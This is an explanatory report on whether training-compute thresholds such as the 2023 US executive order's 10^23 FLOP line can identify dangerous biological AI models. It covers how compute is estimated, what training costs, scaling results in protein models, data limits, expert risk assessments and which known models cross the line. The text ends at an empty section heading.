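# Training-compute reporting thresholds for biological AI models: what they catch, what they miss and what could replace them

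## What is a compute reporting threshold for biological AI?

A compute reporting threshold is a legal rule that requires a developer to tell a government about an AI model once its training takes more than a set amount of computation. The best-known example for biological AI is the United States' Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 arithmetic operations, a thousand times lower than the threshold for all other models. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. It remains an open question whether the amount of computation can be used to identify the few biological models that could materially help someone cause a pandemic or a comparable harm.

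### What biological AI models do

A biological AI model is trained on biological data, mostly sequences of letters that represent proteins, DNA and RNA. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are about 20 common kinds, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does in a cell. Public databases hold billions of such sequences. A model can learn patterns in them much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in written language, and many biological models use the same neural network design, the transformer.

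*Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by the research institute Epoch AI, sorts nearly a hundred of these models by task. Some, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. Others, such as ProGen, generate new protein sequences intended to meet a structural or functional requirement. Models of genetic sequence, such as HyenaDNA, locate the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. Other models estimate how a protein will bind to another molecule. Some tools predict properties of pathogens, such as whether a virus could evade a vaccine, which is useful to vaccine developers but is also one source of the security concern.

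Most of these are specialised biological tools, built for one task and usually small and cheap to train. Biological foundation models, such as ESM3 for proteins and Evo 2 for genomes, are larger. Developers train them on a large, broad set of unlabelled sequences without a single task in mind, and users then adapt them, often by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset). The distinction isn't strict, because specialised tools can also be adapted to new tasks. Epoch AI points out that researchers adapted AlphaFold 2, built for structure prediction, to judge whether changing one amino acid disrupts a human protein.

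General-purpose language models, which learn mainly from human text, raise a different worry from biological tools. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead writes that a chatbot might help a scientific novice reach knowledge that experts already have, though he calls this hypothesis controversial. Some biological tools could instead advance the scientific frontier and help a malicious actor develop a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly than any known one. Halstead thinks most biological tools present limited risks. He also notes that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI, so the concern is what the tools would add to what people can already do.

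A single system can raise both worries. Biological tools require programming skill and scientific training, but Halstead expected that general-purpose models could in time operate them for novices. Developers are also merging the two kinds of model. *Trion-1* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) unifies language, protein sequence and protein structure in a single model. A rule that treats biological models as a separate class has to define which class such hybrids belong to.

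### How to count training compute

To train a model, a computer repeatedly passes data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values.

Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform up to 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, one A100 would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^23 in a week would take about 530 A100s.

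For a transformer, a developer can estimate the total before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is the unit in which a model reads its data, typically one amino acid for a protein model. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The network first multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and it fits badly where a model applies the same parameters many times to one input, as some structure predictors do.

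xTrimoPGLM-100B makes a convenient worked case. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, trained this protein language model in 2023. It has 100 billion parameters and learned from one trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI, and *A Comprehensive Review of Transformer-based language models for Protein Sequence Analysis* (2025) has the same two figures. So:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

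That is six times the order's biological threshold. The figure may be an underestimate, because the developers wrote in July 2023 that training was still under way.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware. Epoch AI reports that the developers used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023, about 163 days. At full speed throughout, those chips would have performed 3.4 × 10^24 operations. The formula's answer implies that they did useful work at about 18 per cent of full speed. An estimate based only on the hardware, assuming a more usual 40 per cent, would be roughly 1.3 × 10^24, more than double the formula's answer. Both estimates put xTrimoPGLM-100B above the 10^23 threshold, but for a model closer to it, the choice of method could determine whether the model counts as crossing it.

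### What 10^23 operations cost

Which developers can reach the threshold depends on how much the computation costs. A developer could rent H100 chips, the generation after the A100. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its nominal maximum, the threshold's 10^23 operations would take 2.5 × 10^8 chip-seconds, or about 69,000 chip-hours. A hundred chips would finish in 29 days.

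Rental prices vary with the seller and the contract. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a market price of $2.82 per H100 per hour, and its dated series ends at $2.80 in March 2026. The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites the data firm Silicon Data for a price close to $3 in August 2026. On-demand rental from a single cloud company can cost much more. Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50, effective 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The table uses $2.82 and $4.50.

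| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2.82 an hour | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (biological line) | 69,444 | about $196,000 | about $312,500 |
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP (xTrimoPGLM-100B) | 416,667 | about $1.2 million | about $1.9 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (general line) | 69.4 million | about $196 million | about $312.5 million |

These sums cover only chip rental for one successful run, not salaries, data preparation or earlier trial runs. A team that used its chips as inefficiently as the 18 per cent figure implies would pay more than twice as much. Even so, a well-funded university laboratory or a start-up could cross the biological threshold, while only very large firms could cross the general one. Heim and Koessler warn that a threshold for a single field may become unworkable if too many actors can afford to cross it.

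As computation gets cheaper over the long run, more developers can afford to train models that reach a fixed threshold. But in 2026 rental prices for H100 chips rose 35 per cent, according to data from the firm Ornn cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of the White House order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to obtain reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security,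 the economy or public health. One example in the order is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons.

A developer can't tell from that definition alone whether it must report, because the last part requires a judgement about what a model can do. Section 4.2(b) therefore required the Secretary to define technical conditions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until those conditions were defined, two numerical thresholds would apply. The general threshold covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The biological threshold covered any model trained with more than 10^23 such operations and "using primarily biological sequence data". The order defines many terms, but not "primarily" or "biological sequence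 data".

The same subsection set a third threshold, for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that could sustain that speed would reach the biological threshold in under 17 minutes and the general threshold in less than 12 days.

A company above either model line had to report on three matters:

- its ongoing or planned training and development activities, with the physical and digital security that protected the training process;
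- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and any steps the company had taken in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. Heim and Koessler observe that the order did not require companies to run such tests or secure their models, although a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. Section 4.2 also did not require companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

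The Commerce Department began with the general threshold. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, it sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers of dual-use foundation models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent system of quarterly notifications for training runs above 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2024). Models trained primarily on biological sequences were to have "a separate survey". The proposal counted one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations, as in the formula above.

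No official explanation for the 10^23 figure has come to light. Section 4.2 doesn't give one, and neither does the Commerce Department's proposed rule, which repeats the figure. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, took the lower threshold to mean that a model trained on biological sequences needs less computation to become dangerous. Heim and Koessler describe both thresholds as designed to capture future models. That fits Epoch AI's account of the field in 2023, when leading biological models had used 10^22 FLOP or more and only xTrimoPGLM-100B was known to exceed 10^23. If Heim and Koessler are right, the threshold was set near the top of what existing models had used, and could have been chosen without measuring danger at that level. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both could be.

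### False negatives and false positives

A trigger is a test that decides whether a legal duty applies to a model. It could be based on training compute, the content of the training data or the model's measured capabilities. For general-purpose models, Heim and Koessler favor compute partly because it correlates with what a model can do. Developers can also calculate it easily, even before training begins, and outside parties such as cloud providers can verify it. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Most of these advantages follow from how compute is calculated, so they also apply to biological models. The correlation with capability and risk does not automatically apply, and Heim and Koessler say they are uncertain whether a compute threshold for biology makes sense.

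A trigger can fail by missing a high-risk model (a false negative) or by catching a low-risk one (a false positive). Heim and Koessler call a threshold "underinclusive" if it misses risky models and "overinclusive" if it burdens harmless ones.

No compute threshold works well if compute correlates poorly with risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that there are 200 biological models, that 10 of them are high-risk, and that a threshold catches the 20 trained with the most compute. If risk rose strictly with compute, those 20 would include all 10 high-risk models, so the threshold would produce 10 false positives and no false negatives. If risk were unrelated to compute, the 20 would include one high-risk model on average. The threshold would then miss nine high-risk models and produce 19 false positives. Lowering it to catch 100 models would add about four high-risk models and 76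 false positives.

The two errors also have different consequences. Under a rule that requires only a report, a false positive means that a developer files paperwork and an official reads it, after which the official can set the model aside. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute in this way, as a first filter, and decide what safeguards a model needs through closer examination. A false negative means the model never gets that examination, which is a reason to set the threshold low. That reason weakens as the rule requires more of developers, or as reports become too numerous for staff to read. A threshold that an academic laboratory can cross for a few hundred thousand dollars could produce many reports.

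To count either error, someone must first decide which models are high-risk on grounds other than compute. The relevant test is whether a model has a capability of concern, meaning it can do something that could materially help to cause a pandemic or comparable harm. When Halstead wrote, in the months after the order, no one had published an assessment of the risk from current or future biological tools. The 10^23 threshold therefore took effect before anyone outside government could check it against a list of the models it should catch.

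## Does more training compute make a biological model more capable, or more dangerous?

A compute threshold can identify dangerous models only if training compute predicts capability and capability predicts danger. Researchers have studied the link between compute and capability closely in general-purpose language models, but much less in biological models, where results so far are mixed. Larger protein models predict natural sequences better, but past a certain size they get worse at predicting the effects of mutations. The capabilities most relevant to a pandemic seem to depend less on compute than on experimental data that scientists have not yet collected.

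### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their argument for compute thresholds on scaling laws, the empirical patterns by which a large model's loss falls as its training compute rises. Loss measures prediction error, and is high when the model gives little probability to the word that comes next. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and better performance tends to go with more potential for misuse. Compute is therefore linked to risk only through loss and capability, and each link in that chain is an imperfect correlation. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

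They favour compute anyway, because better measures are harder to obtain and usually come later. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer that knows it will cross a compute threshold can tighten its security before training starts, which lowers the chance that someone steals the weights. Cloud companies can also verify a customer's compute without seeing the model's design or training data.

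For a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold also gets a weaker model, which reduces the risk the threshold is meant to address. Benchmark thresholds lack this advantage, because a developer might hold down a score on one test without making the model much less capable. Better training methods lower the compute needed for a given capability over the years, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion, and say regulators can respond by updating the threshold.

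Because compute is a crude measure, they want it to trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government. More demanding duties should depend on a more precise measure, such as capability test results. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller study only if it does. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a large audience is not in itself a harm.

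Much of this case depends on scaling laws. Heim and Koessler write that a threshold for a single field makes sense only where compute and risk are strongly related, and they found little research on whether that holds in biology. They think data quality and other factors matter much more for specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2 than for general-purpose models. The specialised tools also take about a hundred times less compute than those models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also cover small developers. They are more open to a threshold for models such as ESM3, which resemble language models, though scaling studies of those were scarce too.

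### Hooker's objections

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the opposing case. It summarizes for policymakers a longer essay by Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research lab. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

Hooker disputes that compute is a reliable guide to capability. Developers can improve a model without a matching increase in training compute, for example by removing duplicates from the data, fine-tuning the model, or connecting it to external tools. New designs can matter even more, as the transformer did for language models. Cohere also lists small language models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), which beats Falcon (180 billion). That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts parameters rather than compute. A small model can take as much compute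 to train as a large one if it is trained on much more data.

Her other main objection is that capability is a poor guide to risk. Risk also depends on what the training data contain, where people use the model and what the developer has done to make it safer. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by wattage alone, when the same wattage may run a refrigerator or flow through a bare live wire. Training data matter especially in biology, where two models of equal size and compute would carry different risks if one were trained on plant enzymes and the other on human pathogens.

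Hooker also expects thresholds to change how developers behave. Some might keep training compute just below the threshold and improve the model by other means. This contradicts Heim and Koessler's claim that developers would give up a lot by reducing compute. Who is right depends on how much performance a developer loses by training a smaller model.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's critique lacks nuance about the purpose of a threshold, since a first filter can tolerate an imperfect correlation. This is a good answer to the complaint about false positives but a much weaker one on false negatives, though they say other regulations can partly cover the models a threshold misses.

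### How protein models respond to scale

Protein language models allow a fairly direct test of scaling, because developers often release the same design in several sizes. In one common form of training, the developer hides some amino acids in a natural protein sequence, and the model assigns a probability to each possible amino acid at each gap. Loss is low when the model gives the true amino acids a high probability. Larger models have lower loss. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Columbia University, states that scaling has also improved the modelling of protein structure.

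The pattern is different for fitness prediction, which means estimating how a mutation affects how a protein works. It is closer to the security concern than filling gaps in a sequence, because researchers use it to design proteins and track how viruses change. Hou and colleagues report that in three families of protein models, mid-sized versions predict fitness better than the largest ones.

| Model family | Better predictors of fitness (parameters) | Larger versions they outperform (parameters) |
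|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million and 3 billion | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

The largest ESM-2 model has 23 times as many parameters as the 650-million-parameter version, so training it on the same number of tokens takes about 23 times the compute. Training the 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM took about six times the compute set as the order's biological threshold. If its 3-billion-parameter version was trained on the same trillion tokens, that took about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the threshold. The order would then have covered the 100-billion-parameter model but not the 3-billion-parameter one, which predicts fitness better.

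The reason for the decline lies in how researchers get a fitness estimate out of a language model. They compare the probability of the new amino acid with that of the original:

score = ln(probability of the new amino acid ÷ probability of the original)

A score near zero suggests a harmless mutation, and a strongly negative score suggests a damaging one. If a model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.3 and one alternative a probability of 0.1, that mutation scores ln(0.1 ÷ 0.3), or about −1.1. If a larger model gives the original 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other 19 amino acids, every alternative scores about −7.5, and the scores no longer separate damaging mutations from harmless ones. A very small model can fail in the opposite way, by giving all 20 amino acids the same probability, so that every mutation scores zero.

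Hou and colleagues show both failures in PTEN, a much-studied human protein. They compared six ESM-2 models, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, with two sets of laboratory measurements. They scored each model by its Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the same order as the experiment and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The model with 150 million parameters reached 0.55 on measurements of cell growth and 0.46 on measurements of protein stability. The smallest and largest models both stayed below 0.3. The size of that drop is for one protein, not an average, but the team observed similar results in other proteins where performance rises and then falls with model size.

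Across 154 experiments, ESM-2 models predicted fitness best when they gave the natural sequence a moderate probability, about 0.3 per amino acid. For proteins in that range, models of every size did about equally well. The larger models did worse overall because they gave more proteins a probability above that range. The decline therefore applies to fitness predictions read straight from the probabilities, without training on any measured mutations. A large model might still do better than a small one after fine-tuning on laboratory results.

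Even models trained with the same compute can make different predictions. Hou and colleagues examined five copies of ESM-1v, an older model. The copies share a design and a training dataset but started from different random settings. Their predictions differed substantially for about a tenth of the proteins. In the most extreme case, one copy assigned a protein's natural sequence an average probability of about 0.33 per amino acid, and another assigned it about 0.10.

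The effect of compute is harder to determine for ESM3 and Evo 2, the two biological foundation models that come up most often in policy debates. Hou and colleagues class ESM3 as a hybrid because it combines sequence with structure and other information. They note that models outside the protein-language group are usually released in only one size, so researchers can't compare smaller and larger versions. Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, was trained on genomes, so results for proteins may not carry over to it.

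### ProteinGym and a model with few parameters

The fitness measurements in these comparisons come from ProteinGym, a public benchmark for models that predict the effects of mutations. It collects experiments in which scientists made many variants of a protein and measured each one. ProteinGymPy, a software package that distributes the data, includes 217 such experiments on 186 proteins, along with the performance of 79 models.

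GEMME lines up related proteins from different organisms and estimates from their evolutionary history which positions tolerate change. Although it has only a handful of parameters, it ranked tenth of 72 models in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera's (2025) review of the field for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research network. It performed better than some much larger protein language models.

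Hou and colleagues help explain this. They found that a language model predicts fitness well when its probabilities match the patterns of variation among a protein's natural relatives. GEMME works from those patterns directly, so it doesn't need a large training run to learn them.

Nine models also ranked above GEMME, and the ranking doesn't show how much compute they used. ProteinGym covers proteins from many kinds of organism, so an overall rank can hide how well a model handles viral proteins, which matter more for pandemic risk than most of the others. GEMME's result shows that a model can do well on this task with almost no training compute, but not that compute is useless.

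Rivera's further claim that training compute is no guide to a model's capabilities is too strong, because loss falls steadily as protein models grow. His other example supports a narrower claim, that compute figures mean little when the models do different jobs. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took several hundred times less compute than AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, yet Rivera considers design potentially more hazardous. The compute that a task takes has no fixed relation to what someone could do with the result.

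GEMME also complicates Hooker's proposal to replace fixed compute thresholds with moving ones, which would catch models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks. A rule that caught the top fifth of models on ProteinGym would have caught GEMME. But ProteinGym measures how well a model answers an ordinary laboratory question, and a high score isn't evidence of a capability of concern, so a benchmark threshold would need a benchmark that measures danger.

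### Data as the main constraint

Developers are still adding compute to biological models, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI analysed the models with the most training compute and found that compute for protein language models grew about 3.7-fold a year after a slowdown around May 2021. For specialised protein models, it grew about 2.2-fold a year after a similar slowdown around May 2022. Both estimates are rough, and the range for specialised models runs from 1.1 to 7.4. The 3.7-fold rate is close to the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler give for AI models in general. Slower growth in the compute developers use doesn't by itself show that extra compute has stopped helping.

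In its 2026 survey of 1,196 biological models, Epoch AI concludes that compute is probably not the main constraint on what such models can do. It considers data availability and quality more important, and suggests that compute might matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. The conclusion is notable because Epoch's work usually centres on training compute. However, it is a judgement based on a survey of the field, not an experiment, and compute estimates exist for only a small share of the models surveyed.

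An expert committee similarly calls data the leading indicator of new AI capabilities in the life sciences in the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The committee points to AlphaFold, which could learn to predict protein structures because experimenters had already determined the structures of about 200,000 different proteins and deposited them in a public database in a standard form. Outside protein structures and genetic sequences, biological data are fragmented, and reliable datasets for training models are scarce.

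Data are especially scarce for the traits that make a virus dangerous. Databases contain millions of viral sequences, but scientists have measured traits such as infectivity or the ability to escape immunity for only a few of them. Even for the virus that causes Covid-19, detailed measurements cover a small fraction of possible mutations, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the Academies' chapter on data.

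Natural selection leaves traces in sequences, so a protein language model can predict the effects of mutations without training on any measurements. But the spread of a virus depends on how its proteins interact with one another, with the host's cells and with the immune system. Sequences record these interactions only indirectly. A developer who used ten times the training compute would still lack the measurements needed to connect a virus's sequence with how it spreads.

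Some datasets come from simulations that take a great deal of computation, so a developer with enough chips might make up part of a data shortage. The National Academies mention this route, but they expect progress on the most worrying capabilities to follow new datasets, and they recommend that US agencies watch for those datasets. For instance, if researchers assembled a large collection of viral sequences linked to records of how each virus spread, agencies should check for new models that predict transmissibility.

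If the supply of data limits progress, capabilities may also improve less steadily than scaling laws suggest. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) expect biological tools to improve unevenly because biological data are expensive to produce and often proprietary. A regulator that tracked compute could then see it grow for years with little change in risk, followed by a sudden change in risk when someone published the right dataset.

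### What capable models could add to a biological threat

A more capable model is more dangerous only if someone could use the added capability to cause serious harm. The National Academies committee examined three harmful applications of biological tools, from the simplest design problem to the most complex, and its findings differed for each.

Tools available in 2025 could design individual molecules, including toxins. The committee expected any harm to stay local, because a toxin doesn't reproduce or spread from person to person. Tools were much less able to help someone make an existing pathogen more harmful. Some could model particular features related to virulence, the severity of the disease a pathogen causes. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a summary of another Academies chapter, gives the example of predicting whether particular viral variants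 escape antibodies. But virulence and transmissibility emerge from many interacting parts, and the data to model them together did not exist. The committee found no tool that could design a new virus from scratch, and it knew of no dataset that could train one. It thought such a tool would be the greatest increase in pandemic risk that AI could bring.

Capability and danger therefore did not rise together across these cases. The tools were best at designing single molecules, where the possible harm was smallest in scale, and worst at designing whole viruses, where it was largest. A protein model could improve for years at the tasks it already does well without coming much closer to enabling a pandemic.

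These findings apply to the tools of 2025. The committee expected them to need revision, and it recommended reassessing the risk if developers produced a model that could reliably generate a novel virus able to replicate. It also considered model capability within a wider framework for judging biological threats that the National Academies published in 2018. That framework covers how usable a technology is, how usable the product would be as a weapon, what resources an attacker would need and how well society could limit the damage. Training compute relates mainly to the usability of the technology, and only indirectly.

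Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published evidence at the end of 2024 and found it thin, with many studies that were speculative or had weak methods. They knew of no case in which someone had used a biological AI tool to cause harm. The tools also had clear shortcomings in ordinary research. For example, structures predicted by AlphaFold worked less well than experimentally determined ones in the software that drug designers use to test how molecules bind. The reviewers inferred that tools with these shortcomings would be of limited help in designing something harmful, and that a user would still need specialist skills, materials and a laboratory.

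They did not rule out the risk, and they called it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility. The evidence on biological tools is thin in large part because few researchers have looked for the danger. Only 2.3 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey had a reported test for risky capabilities, and about two-thirds of those were leading general-purpose language models.

Peppin and colleagues also reject compute thresholds as impractical for biological tools, because most of them take so little compute. Their paper does not independently support Hooker's critique, since she co-wrote it and Peppin, its lead author, worked at the same Cohere lab. In a separate assessment, a National Academies committee also found that pandemic-scale capabilities were out of reach at the time, though it was more definite that tools could already design toxins.

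### Whether a design is itself a hazard

Some protein designers argue that a biological model's output isn't dangerous until someone makes it in a laboratory. In March 2024, researchers in the field published commitments on the responsible use of AI for protein design, which had 186 signatories by April 2025. At a workshop in January 2025, several members of this community said that a computational design is only information, that a hazard may arise when someone turns it into a physical molecule, and that most designs need extensive laboratory screening before anyone knows which ones work. Rivera, who reports the argument, notes that the designers want stronger safeguards at the point where designs become physical. In practice, this largely means that DNA synthesis companies should check what their customers order.

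Other bodies agree with the factual part of this argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that someone must physically make and evaluate an AI-generated design to find out whether it has any practical value or poses a predicted risk. The National Academies found that AI tools don't necessarily remove the obstacles to producing what they design.

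Rivera accepts that someone must build a design before it can cause harm, but he doubts that the need to test candidates in the laboratory will protect people for long. The number a team must test depends on how often designs succeed. To find one that works, a team should expect to make and test about a thousand designs if one in a thousand succeeds, but about ten if one in ten does. More reliable models would therefore reduce the laboratory work needed to turn a design into a working molecule. The National Academies suggest that automated laboratories could also make building and testing easier. Rivera adds that identifying a threat at the design stage is more effective than waiting until someone has built it.

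The dispute is partly about timing, because the designers describe how much testing current tools require, while Rivera is concerned with tools that may appear within a few years. It is also about who should bear the burden, since checks on DNA orders fall on a limited number of companies and controls on models fall on the many academic groups that develop them. Rivera shares some of the designers' caution on this point and thinks managed access, in which users can run a model only after checks, is not yet justified for current tools.

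His reply gives a reason to pay attention to models before anyone uses their designs, but not a reason to select those models by compute. If the danger grows as designs become more reliable, a government needs to know how often a model's designs work, which only laboratory tests can establish. Rivera recommends that US agencies first define which capabilities of biological tools would be dangerous and then add extra review for those capabilities.

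## Which models would a 10^23 threshold catch, and which would it miss?

According to published figures, four well-known biological models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP: Evo 2, ESM3, xTrimoPGLM-100B and, by a small margin, AlphaFold 3. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, used about 1/470 of the threshold amount. Most biological models released since late 2024 are probably far below the threshold too. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would have to fall to about 10^20 FLOP to catch RFdiffusion, and a training run of that size costs around $200 in chip rental.

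### Compute figures for well-known models

Few developers of biological models publish their training compute, so outsiders often have to estimate it. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate the compute for their own model, Evo 2, and for several others. The table combines their figures with those from other sources, in descending order of compute.

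| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Kind of figure | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | Arc Institute and partners, 2025 | 2.25 × 10^24 | Developers' estimate | Weights, code and data open |
| ESM3 98B | EvolutionaryScale, 2024 | 1.07 × 10^24 | Developer's own report | Unreleased, but a small version is open |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Tsinghua University and BioMap, 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | Estimate from parameters and tokens | Closed |
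| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, 2024 | 1.38 × 10^23 | Stated without a calculation | Hosted access at release, without code |
| Evo 2 7B | Arc Institute and partners, 2025 | about 9.4 × 10^22 | Estimate from parameters and tokens | Weights, code and data open |
| ESM-2 15B | Meta, 2022 | between 10^22 and 10^23 | Rough estimate | Open weights |
| RFdiffusion | Baker laboratory, University of Washington, 2023 | 2.14 × 10^20 | Stated without a calculation | Open weights |

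The ESM3 figure is the firmest. In its table *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI lists the developer's reported total of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and checks it against the formula, which gives 1.06 × 10^24 for 98 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion processed tokens. EvolutionaryScale also reports 771 billion unique tokens. Using that number in the formula would give 4.5 × 10^23, less than half the true total, because the model processed much of its data more than once. ESM3 is above the threshold on either count, but the same mistake could make a smaller model appear to fall below it.

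The Evo 2 figure also comes from the formula, applied to 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens. The hardware provides a rough check. AIwire's *Cracking Biology’s Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species* (2025) reports that training ran for several months on more than 2,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, 2,000 of those chips would complete 2.25 × 10^24 operations in about 33 days. Training may have taken longer because the chips ran less efficiently, or because the developers also used them for Evo 2's smaller versions. Either way, the large version would still be far above the threshold. At the rental price of $2.82 an hour used earlier, its computation would cost about $4.4 million.

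ESM-2's training compute is known only as a range. Epoch AI's early survey of sequence models put the 15-billion-parameter version at 10^22 FLOP or more and named xTrimoPGLM-100B as the model that exceeded 10^23. A model of ESM-2's size would cross the threshold after training on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The figures for AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion come from Rivera, who does not show how they were derived.

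All of these models are far below the order's general threshold of 10^26. Evo 2, the largest, used about 2.3% of that much compute. Without a separate, much lower threshold for biology, the order would not have required a report on any of them.

The table does not list every model above 10^23. Halstead counted three in the months after the order: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Epoch AI thinks the biological threshold probably did not apply to Galactica, a language model trained partly on biological databases, because most of its training data were text. ProGen3's 46-billion-parameter version may also exceed 10^23. It would cross the threshold after training on about 360 billion tokens if every parameter were used to process each token.

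It is harder to tell which of the more recent models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's 2026 survey still gives Evo 2 and xTrimo's 100-billion-parameter model as examples of the largest biology-specific models, but it has compute estimates for only a small subset of the models it covers. Epoch AI also has limited insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use. A company could have trained a model above 10^23 without publishing anything about it. One of the better arguments for a reporting duty is that it would cover such a model, which no survey of published papers could find.

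### Models close to the threshold

The smaller version of Evo 2 is so close to the threshold that a rounding decision determines which side it falls on. Its developers call it the 7B model, but its exact size is 6.5 billion parameters. It learned from 2.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

6 × 6.5 × 10^9 × 2.4 × 10^12 = 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 6 per cent below the threshold. Rounding the parameter count to 7 billion gives 1.01 × 10^23, just above it. The formula also leaves out some operations that increase in number as a model reads longer stretches of sequence at once. Brixi and colleagues trained both versions on stretches of up to a million tokens, and they note that their compute estimates don't account for sequence length. If the omitted operations made up 7 per cent of the total, the smaller version would also have crossed the threshold.

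The large version took about 24 times as much compute as the small one, and the extra compute improved it. For instance, it was more sensitive to deletions in the genes for some small RNA molecules, which help regulate other genes, and its scores tracked the stability of human messenger RNA more closely. But there is no sign of a sudden change in capability between 9.4 × 10^22 and 10^23. Any fixed threshold separates some models trained with nearly the same compute, which matters little as long as the only consequence of crossing it is a report.

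AlphaFold 3 is on the other side of the threshold, but its position is less certain than the figure of 1.38 × 10^23 suggests. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* sets out how its researchers estimate training compute and how far wrong they think each estimate could be. They prefer to count operations rather than estimate from the hardware, and they grade each result by the range in which they are 90 per cent confident the true value lies:

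- "Confident" means within a factor of 3.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31.

Rivera's figures have no such grade. Even if the AlphaFold 3 figure deserved the best grade, the true value could be anywhere from 4.6 × 10^22 to 4.1 × 10^23, a range that includes the threshold. The usual formula also fits structure predictors such as AlphaFold 3 badly. RFdiffusion's position below the threshold is much less sensitive to error. Even if its figure were too low by a factor of 31, training would have taken only 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifteenth of the threshold.

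These uncertainties affect outsiders more than developers, who can usually determine a model's training compute from their own logs. An official who suspects that a developer failed to report a model has to rely on estimates like these.

### AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion

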